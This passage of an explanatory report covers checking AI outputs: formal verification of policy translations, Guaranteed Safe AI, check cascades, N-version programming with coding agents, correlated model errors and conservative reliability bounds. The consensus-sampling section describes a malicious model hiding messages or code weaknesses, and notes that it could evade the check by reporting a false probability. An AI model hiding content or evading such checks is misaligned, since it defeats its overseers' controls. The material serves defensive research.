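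An and colleagues argue that the many rejections are acceptable because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. In tests on policies from six businesses, using translations that experts had corrected, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mostly because of the repeated translation.

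Correcting a policy's automatic translation by hand also helps. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of expert work raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and lowered the number of wrong answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. One problem was that the automatic translation had turned a rule and its exception into two contradictory rules. The policy denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later made an exception for passengers refused boarding. The test was small, and the experts had kept only about a third of the examples separate from their corrections.

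The service also ignores anything the policy has no variable for. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the claim "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may count as valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to check whether the diagnosis in an AI-written radiology report follows from the report's findings. This removes unsupported diagnoses. But if the model overlooked a tumour, the report can pass the check even though both its findings and its diagnosis are wrong.

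### Checking generated code

Code is already in a formal language, so a checker can test it without translating it first. The checks differ in how much they cover. Suppose a language model writes a function that calculates refunds. A type checker can confirm that the function returns a number rather than text. Tests can confirm that it gives the right refund for ten sample orders. A proof can establish that the refund never exceeds the price paid for every possible order, but only if someone has stated this requirement formally.

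Some faults are visible without such a statement. For example, a program that writes outside its own memory often crashes, and a tool can detect this automatically. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a program that lets one user read another's records. That is a fault only if the policy forbids it, and the code doesn't contain the policy.

AutoCedar has a language model write access rules in Cedar. A conventional program translates these rules into formulas and checks them against a formal specification for every possible request. If the rules fail, the program returns an example of a request that they handle wrongly, and the model tries again. AutoCedar eventually met the specification in all 221 test tasks. Cedar is much simpler than the languages used for most software, but Claude's work on con-leche, the verified Lean kernel, shows that models can also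 help to verify more complicated programs.

AutoCedar did less well when it had to work out the specification from ordinary text. Vatsa and colleagues compared its rules with independently prepared correct rules in 200 cases. The two sets permitted exactly the same requests in 178 cases (89%), versus 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the rules directly.

A mistake can survive the proof if it is also in the specification. One AutoCedar example, about a musician sharing an album, includes the sentence "Band members may download any track." A model might give each user a role and permit downloads for anyone whose role is "band member". Members of every other band could then download the album. The final check can't detect this, because the specification it uses contains the same mistake. AutoCedar tries to prevent such errors by writing rules only after a person or another model has approved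 each small part of the specification.

### When the translation is wrong

*Position* (2026) argues that language models can safely translate text into logic as long as a sound conventional checker makes the final decision. But a correct check doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means the same thing as the original sentence, as Karazoupis's false Goldbach proof showed.

Wang and colleagues found several such mistakes when OpenAI's o1 model wrote AgentSpec rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. For the household robot, o1 turned "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, even watering a plant. Another rule didn't treat putting a kettle full of wine on a stove as unsafe. The model's traffic rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the researchers'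 own rules did so in all eight. Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes than o1, but AutoCedar's results show that the problem remained in 2026.

Comparing translations from several models, as Amazon does, catches mistakes that only one model makes, but fails when all the models misinterpret a sentence in the same way. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead uses fixed rules to derive possible readings of a sentence, and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. If the check is inconclusive, it abstains. But the certified reading may not be the one the writer intended. For example, "Students and seniors with a card get a discount" could mean that both groups need a card or that only seniors do. If a shop meant the first but used a translation certified for the second, it would lose money by giving discounts to students without cards.

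In *interwhen* (2026), a language model translates a policy into a formal specification, then writes a checker in Lean and proves that the checker meets the specification. The proof doesn't cover the first step, so if the model misreads the policy, the checker will enforce the misreading.

People can compare a specification with the original text, but they need help. In a user study for *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), people reviewed changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, they were 39% accurate without assistance and 93% accurate with a tool that describes exactly which requests a policy allows. The tool uses a language model to simplify the description, measures how closely the simplified version matches the policy, and discards it if the match is too poor. For generated code, *LLMs + Security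 = Trouble* (2026) describes Astrogator, which states the user's intention in a language precise enough for verification but readable enough for the user to confirm.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A precise translation is possible only if the requirement itself is precise. "Refund no more than the customer paid" is, but "do no harm" isn't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless argue that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee has three parts:

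- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a limit on the probability that it doesn't

They argue mainly that testing can't rule out rare or deliberately hidden failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory has since reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The verifier could check each of the neural network's outputs, so it wouldn't need to explain the network itself.

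Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals ["speculative"]. They doubt that general rules can provide assurance, because a guard would need an accurate model of the situation to apply them. For example, a guard may be unable to tell whether someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite a text is improving their English or hiding plagiarism. They see some value in having a language model output its premises and reasoning in a solver's language, so that a checker could test the logic and look up the facts. But they class this as an unassured guard, because its protection depends on the model and the checker failing independently.

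Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may work in normal situations but fail once an AI system optimises for it. Errors in the world model also add up. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a 1,000-step plan that provably meets the specification has only about a 37% chance of going entirely as modelled.

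Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI capable of carrying out a dangerous plan must be able to predict the plan's effects, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't follow that people could understand and check them. They acknowledge this difficulty for models of human behaviour, and suggest that the verifier could allow for a range of things people might do without predicting which they will do. As with the car in town traffic, this could make the system too cautious to be useful.

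The verifier has advanced the furthest of the three parts since 2024, as the AI-written proofs in Lean show. Specifications have advanced in narrow areas such as refunds and file access, where language models draft the rules and people correct them. Systems in these areas avoid most of the world-modelling problem because they only need facts from a database. LeanGuard's guarantee assumes that the database is accurate and that every important action passes through the checker. Nobody has to predict what a customer will do with a refund, but a guarantee against harmful medical advice would have to cover what the patient does next.

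## Combining several checks or versions

Since every check on a language model misses something, developers often use several. A refund might have to pass a rule check, a comparison with the customer's earlier orders and a human reviewer. How much safety this adds depends mainly on whether the checks miss the same cases.

### Misses and false alarms in a cascade

Suppose a cascade has three checks, and each misses 10% of dangerous outputs. If their misses are independent, a dangerous output has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, chance of passing all three. If they all miss the same outputs, 10% still get through, the same as with one check.

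Most cascades fall somewhere in between. Engineers can find out where by measuring how often each check misses the bad outputs that earlier checks let through. If the first check misses 10% of bad outputs, the second misses half of those, and the third misses 80% of the ones that got past the second, the combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4%.

False alarms accumulate too, because any one check can reject an output. Three checks that each reject 1% of acceptable outputs together reject up to 3%, or 2.97% if their false alarms are independent. When dangerous outputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If 10 of 10,000 outputs are dangerous, a cascade with the 2.97% rate raises about 297 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

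Ordering the checks well can save time without changing which outputs pass. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 candidate programs. A type checker takes 0.01 seconds per program and rejects 60% of them, while the tests take 10 seconds per program. The cascade takes about 4,010 seconds if the type checker runs first, compared with just over 10,000 if the tests run first. A controller benefits much less, because nearly all its commands are acceptable and go through every check in either order.

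Some designers save more time by letting a quick check accept outputs on its own and sending only doubtful ones to the slower checks. But if the quick check accepts 10% of dangerous outputs, those outputs never reach the slower checks, so the overall miss rate is at least 10%.

### Why an unproved middle layer helps

In a nuclear power station, the limitation system acts first, but the shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, had a target of at most one failure per 10,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs it). The regulator later accepted one failure per 1,000.

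Suppose the control system lets a plant drift out of its normal range ten times a year, and the limitation system corrects nine of these cases. The shutdown system then has to act once a year instead of ten times. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, an unprotected emergency would occur on average once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100. This assumes that the remaining cases aren't unusually hard for the shutdown system.

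Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the limitation system only has to make emergency shutdowns rare enough to tolerate to provide this benefit. A few years of operating records can show whether it does, so nobody has to prove the system correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby reject the more ambitious argument that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will together fail only once in 100 million. That requires their failures to be independent, which testing can't confirm for the same reason it can't confirm ultra-high reliability. Some situations are also hard for every system. They doubt that any developer's test set had included a pedestrian being thrown under a self-driving taxi, as happened with one of Cruise's cars. They add that such cases don't seem to run out as developers collect more of them.

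### N-version programming

Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. Several teams independently write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and a short program called a voter outputs the majority's answer. Unlike the acceptance test in a recovery block, the voter needs no criteria for a correct answer.

With only two versions, the voter can detect a disagreement but can't identify which version is wrong, so the system needs a safe fallback. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when they disagreed.

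Three versions can outvote a single faulty one. If each fails with probability p and their failures are independent, at least two fail with probability

3p² − 2p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. Some supporters concluded that each version would need less testing, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

With more versions, there may be no majority. If five versions output 7, 7, 3, 4 and 9, a consensus voter picks 7 because it is the most common answer. *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance* compared voting methods on twenty versions of a program and generally favoured this rule. But no voting rule helps if most versions give the same wrong answer.

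### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether versions fail independently. They had 27 students, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared each program's 241 yes-or-no results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A single wrong result counted as a failure on that input.

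The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*

Some pairs were much worse than this average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect 0.3 joint failures, but version 20 failed all 323 times that version 8 did.

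About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain after testing are the most likely to be shared.

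### Objections and replies

Avižienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer the main objections:

- **The programs came from a casual process with too little testing.** The programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. Students had also tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which served only to screen them for the experiment.
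- **Other experiments found few shared faults.** Those experiments counted faults but didn't test whether failures were statistically independent. A NASA experiment with 20 versions did, and it also rejected independence. One of the critics had taken part in it.
- **The task was too small to allow much diversity.** The specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 in a later experiment by the critics. But the longer one prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers fewer choices.
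- **Two versions that fail with different wrong answers don't outvote the correct one.** Knight and Leveson reply that a system without a majority still fails to provide an answer.

The last objection is partly valid when there is a safe fallback. If two railway programs fail in different ways, the signals turn red and no trains collide. The reply is right for an aircraft that needs an answer to keep flying.

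The critics' point about students is harder to settle, because all these experiments used them. But one participant with over ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with no professional experience. Knight and Leveson also stress that they never called N-version programming useless. They concluded only that independence didn't hold for this program, so calculations that assume it may overestimate reliability.

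### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how versions can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. A randomly chosen version fails on a given input with probability θ, which is near zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

If two teams work separately, both versions fail on that input with probability θ × θ. To find the overall probability of a joint failure, we average θ² over all the inputs that occur in use. The variance of θ, which measures how much it differs between inputs, equals the mean of θ² minus the square of the mean. So

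probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If versions failed independently, the probability that they fail together would be only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and versions fail together more often than they would if they were independent.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. A version then fails on one in 1,000 inputs on average. But when it does, the input must be from that 1%, so another version has a 10% chance of failing too.

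| | Failures per million inputs if independent | Failures per million inputs with these hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both of two versions | 1 | 100 |
| Majority of three versions | 3 | 280 |

Two versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Voting among three versions still helps, but it reduces failures by a factor of about 3.6, rather than the 330 expected with independent failures.

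Voting can even make failure more likely. If θ is 0.6 on some inputs, one version fails on them 60% of the time, while a majority of three fails 64.8% of the time and a majority of five 68.3%. Most programmers' versions fail on these inputs, so adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Deliberately different methods

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends this model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own θ. The probability of a joint failure is the product of the two mean θs plus the covariance of the two θs, which measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods.

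Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If method A is weak on 1% of inputs and method B on a different 1%, their versions never fail together. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, and θ = 0.1 for both, two versions, one from each method, fail together 50 times per million inputs, half as often as two versions from a single method.

Requiring different programming languages may not change which inputs are hard, but giving one version a different task is more likely to. Ganssle, who edits the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*, gives the example of the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers had 40,000 pages of software requirements. A fifth computer had a much simpler specification that covered only what the Shuttle needed to reach orbit, stay there and land.

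Littlewood and colleagues conclude that we can expect diversity to make systems somewhat more reliable, but that people disagree about how much. To work out the gain from a particular set of versions, engineers have to estimate how much the versions' failures depend on each other, which is hard when failures are rare.

### Versions written by coding agents

N-version programming used to be expensive because it meant paying several teams, but language models can now write extra versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the radar experiment with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

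Of these 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the agent system or the language often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. There were 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

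Most of the trouble came from determining whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 contains them. If the given radius is 6, these programs wrongly answer that the points don't fit.

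Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They call this the strongest evidence yet for N-version programming with coding agents. The improvement in the average is less impressive than it looks, because one bad program caused more than half of all failures, and almost any two others could outvote it. Without that program, the average for single programs would be about 173. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their members made the same mistakes.

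Comparing versions during development may be more useful than voting afterwards. Engineers could have investigated any input on which a faulty program disagreed with one of the 27 others, and corrected the geometry before release.

### Language models with the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and a model from the company Writer that have no publicly known connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same answer to 99.87% of these. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

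This limits what a panel of models can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

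All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time. On another dataset, the panel was right on 77.7% of items, while its best member was right on 84.2%. The items exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people and a third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most. But in a similar test, where the judges chose the better of two answers, the panel was also equivalent to about two independent votes.

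The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose there are four equally common questions. Model A fails on questions 1 and 2, and model B fails on 1 and 3. If model C fails on 1 and 4, all three fail together on question 1, which comes up a quarter of the time. If C fails on 2 and 3 instead, the three never fail together. In both cases, each model fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as it would if their failures were independent.

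Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models were all wrong on the same mathematics problem. This happened on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2% predicted from the models' correlations. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of these problems. Software graded the answers, so some of the 17 may reflect a faulty reference answer instead of 67 mistakes. The limit doesn't apply to a checker that rejects all the answers and passes the question to a person.

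Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both accept the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%.

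Gorbett and colleagues found such a fall in correlation when they paired models from different families and used one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal values. But the joint rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For most teams, a more accurate second model is probably a better choice than one from a different company.

### Consensus sampling

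*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines models in a way that limits risk without assuming that their errors are independent. It focuses mainly on harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a message hidden in an image or a disguised weakness in a program. A model that produces such an output on purpose gives it a much higher probability than other models do, and a simple algorithm can compare these probabilities.

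Users provide k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. They also set a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would generate exactly this output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the output with a probability equal to the result.

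If no output passes within R rounds, the algorithm abstains. With three models, two of them assumed safe, it might work as follows:

| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Program with a hidden weakness | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.5 | 6 in a billion |

The proof is short. In each round, the chance of generating a particular output is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't be higher than the average for the s safe models. Adding up all the unsafe outputs over R rounds gives

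risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

If the two safe models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a hidden weakness, ten rounds raise the risk to at most one in 100 million. This bound holds no matter how malicious model C is, and nobody has to define which outputs are unsafe. But the algorithm needs the true probabilities, so trusted software has to calculate them and draw the samples. If model C could supply a false, tiny probability for its own output, the algorithm would probably accept that output.

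The main drawback is that the algorithm may abstain. Two models overlap to the extent that they give the same outputs similar probabilities. If the two safe models overlap by at least 20%, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 1% for 44. More rounds also raise the upper limit on risk. For long texts, even two harmless language models may overlap so little that the algorithm almost always abstains. It works better for short, constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

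Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would produce a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave its own image a probability of one.

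The method also offers little protection when the safe models aren't very safe. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) says that if users can get around a model's safeguards 5% of the time, a limit of ten times that rate is not very useful. Attacks that work on many models at once also make the "safest" ones riskier. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tracks failed rounds to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

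### Adding a different kind of check

A second model usually has to solve the same problem as the first, so questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Checking an answer can be a different and much easier problem. In the circle example, three programs with the same mistake would all answer that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6. A checker could try one centred at (5, 0), halfway between the two points that are furthest apart. The three points are 5, 5 and 1 away from the centre, so they do fit and the answer is wrong.

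With some checks, engineers don't need to ask whether failures are independent. With 20 trials, Freivalds' test misses fewer than one wrong matrix product in a million. If a chip returns a wrong product once in 1,000 multiplications, fewer than one multiplication in a billion produces an undetected error. Engineers can multiply the two rates because the test's limit holds for every wrong product, however hard the input and whatever caused the error.

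For questions without such a test, Gorbett and colleagues check for contradictions by asking two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the checker can prove it without knowing which claim is true. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of these they also accept the true one. The check exposes 6 shared errors that comparing the two models' answers would miss. It misses the other 4 because both models accept only the false claim, so their answers contain no contradiction.

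A different kind of check can still share a mistake with the program it checks. If the check's author also believes that the smallest circle always passes through all three points, or works from the same faulty specification, the check will accept the wrong answer. In the radar experiment, programmers' self-checks exposed faults that voting had missed, but many were poor. Engineers have a realistic chance of finding such mistakes in a short checker, and if it is simple enough, they may be able to estimate the probability that it has no faults.

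## Calculating how much safety a checker adds

If engineers can estimate the probability that a checker has a critical fault, they can multiply that probability by the failure rate of the component it checks to get a safe upper limit on the failure rate of the pair. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) proved this in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs does not give a safe upper limit.

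### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

The result came from the difficulty of assessing the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the claim was only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands.

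The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and uses no software. Its design is so simple that it might have no faults. Regulators would probably not accept that it is certain to be free of faults, but they might accept a probability such as 99%. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system is one whose design never causes a critical failure, however long it runs. Hardware can still wear out, but engineers understand those failures better and can account for them separately.

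### Why engineers can multiply these two numbers

Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the simple system is imperfect. There are four possible combinations:

| | Simple system perfect | Simple system imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Complex system works | Safe | Safe |
| Complex system fails | Safe | Possible failure |

Only the last combination is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about it, namely that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. This gives

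probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

If pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

Multiplying is correct only if the two events are independent. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) use two imaginary urns to explain why they are independent. The first urn holds a ball for every demand the plant could face, and the ball is black if the complex system fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every version of the simple system that a similar team could have built with the same methods, and the ball is black if that version is imperfect. Each demand is a draw from the first urn, building the simple system is a single draw from the second, and neither draw affects the other.

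If both systems are described by failure rates, whether each one fails depends on the same randomly drawn demand, and a demand that is hard for one program is often hard for the other, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on which demand is drawn, because a perfect system handles every demand correctly.

The proof makes no assumption about how the complex system works, so it also applies to a neural network with a known failure rate. The limit may be far too high, since an imperfect checker probably still works most of the time. If it failed on only one in 100 of the demands on which the network fails, the true failure rate would be 100 times lower than the limit.

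### When doubts about one system spread to the other

In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly. An assessor who sees the complex system fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the plant. If they did, the simple system is probably wrong too.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developers misunderstood the plant. If they did, pA is one in 100 and pB is one in 10, and if they didn't, both are practically zero. On average, pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, the same as before. But the average of their product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is ten times higher than the product of their averages.

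Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third number, C, the probability of a fault that affects both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. They assume that such a fault makes the complex system certain to fail and the simple one certain to be imperfect. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates when there is no shared fault. They suggest one in 100,000 for C. With PA at one in 1,000 and PB at one in 100, the limit is about two in 100,000.

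C soon becomes the largest term. If engineers improved both PA and PB to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby think that a much lower C, such as one in 10 million, could be plausible for shared faults alone. They chose a higher value to also account for any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs. British assessors similarly refuse to accept claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system.

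### Limits that don't depend on the link

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid estimating the link by asking the assessor about each system separately. One of their rules is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too. Multiplying the claims gives one in 100 million, and adding the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

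This rule leaves out how high the failure rate could be in the remaining 15%. An average failure rate has to include those cases, which can make the result useless. In one example, the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below one in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below one in 100. The upper limit on the average is still about one in 20, because in the worst case both doubts are justified at the same time and the pair fails on every demand.

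The limit improves greatly if the assessor can also rule out extreme values. If pA is certainly no higher than one in 1,000 and pB certainly no higher than one in 10, the average is at most about five in a million. Littlewood and Povyakalo give ten in a million, apparently through an arithmetic slip, since their formula gives half that.

Some engineers have used a cruder method. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes a real protection system that had to fail no more than once in a million demands. Its engineers multiplied two failure rates, one in 10,000 and one in 100. They thought these rates were pessimistic enough to make up for any dependence between the two systems.

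Littlewood and Povyakalo doubt this claim and calculate what evidence it would need. Suppose the second system fails once in 1,000 demands. If assessors are 90% confident that the two systems fail together no more often than independent systems would, the pair has to pass 43,667 tests without a failure. That is about ten times as many tests as were feasible for Sizewell B's software. If assessors are 99% confident, 1,055 tests are enough.

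### What failure-free tests add

Engineers learn more from testing a checker if they already have good reasons to think it is perfect. Conservative Bayesian inference calculates how much more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the general method. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then takes every complete set of beliefs consistent with those, updates each one with the test results, and keeps the least favourable prediction.

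For example, suppose proofs and reviews leave an assessor 95% confident that a checker is perfect, with no opinion about how often it would fail otherwise. If an imperfect checker fails with probability x on each demand, then after n demands without a failure, the probability of surviving another m is

(0.95 + 0.05(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (0.95 + 0.05(1 − x)ⁿ)

The least favourable x is neither very high nor very low. A checker that often fails would already have failed in testing, and one that almost never fails would probably survive the next m demands too. Trying every value of x gives these results for large n:

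| Further demands | Lowest probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| n | 98.7% |
| 10n | 96.4% |
| Any number | 95% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use this method for their rule that n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. The calculation assumes that the outcome of one demand doesn't affect the next. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from this assumption can change the result considerably.

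Nobody can have such confidence in a neural network before testing it, so engineers have to estimate pA from tests alone. They need about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that pA is below one in 1,000, and they need new tests whenever they retrain the network. The checker's proofs remain valid after retraining if the checker itself hasn't changed.

Surprisingly, the same method may give no extra confidence that the checker is perfect, however many tests it passes. A checker that fails once in a trillion demands would pass them too. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means failing with a probability below some tiny number ε. If pB is now the probability that the checker isn't quasi-perfect, the limit becomes

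ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

They suggest choosing ε so that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor with two demands a year for 50 years has 100 demands, so an ε of one in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure. But that ε is too high to support a strong claim about each demand. With pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, it raises the limit on the probability of failure per demand from one in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. An ε of one in 10 million raises the limit by only 1%.

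A small ε requires a lot of testing. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, ε is one in a million, and the highest plausible value of pB starts at 78%. It is still 74% after 100,000 failure-free tests, because a system that fails once in 500,000 demands would usually pass that many. After 10 million failure-free tests, it is 0.014%. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues instead look for evidence in the operating record of earlier, similar systems.

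### Adding coverage

A learned controller runs continuously, whereas a protection system acts only on demand. For continuous operation, Littlewood and Rushby replace pA with the controller's rate of dangerous failures per hour, and add the rate of failures caused by parts that the controller and checker share. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and its checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The pair's dangerous failure rate is then at most one per 100,000 hours. If both use a camera whose faults cause a dangerous failure once in 20,000 hours, the limit rises to six per 100,000 hours, five of them from the camera.

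These limits also assume that every dangerous failure violates a property the checker tests. For a learned component, that is often false. Littlewood and Rushby's formula has no term for coverage, but simple arithmetic can add one. Let c be the share of dangerous failures that the checked properties cover. The remaining share, 1 − c, gets through even if the checker is perfect. The covered failures get through only if it is imperfect, so the pair fails with probability at most

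pA × (1 − c + c × pB)

With pA = 0.001, pB = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.00011. Leaving out coverage would give 0.00001, which is too low by a factor of 11.

| Coverage | Failures per million demands, pB = 1% | Failures per million demands, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 703 | 700 |
| 90% | 109 | 100 |
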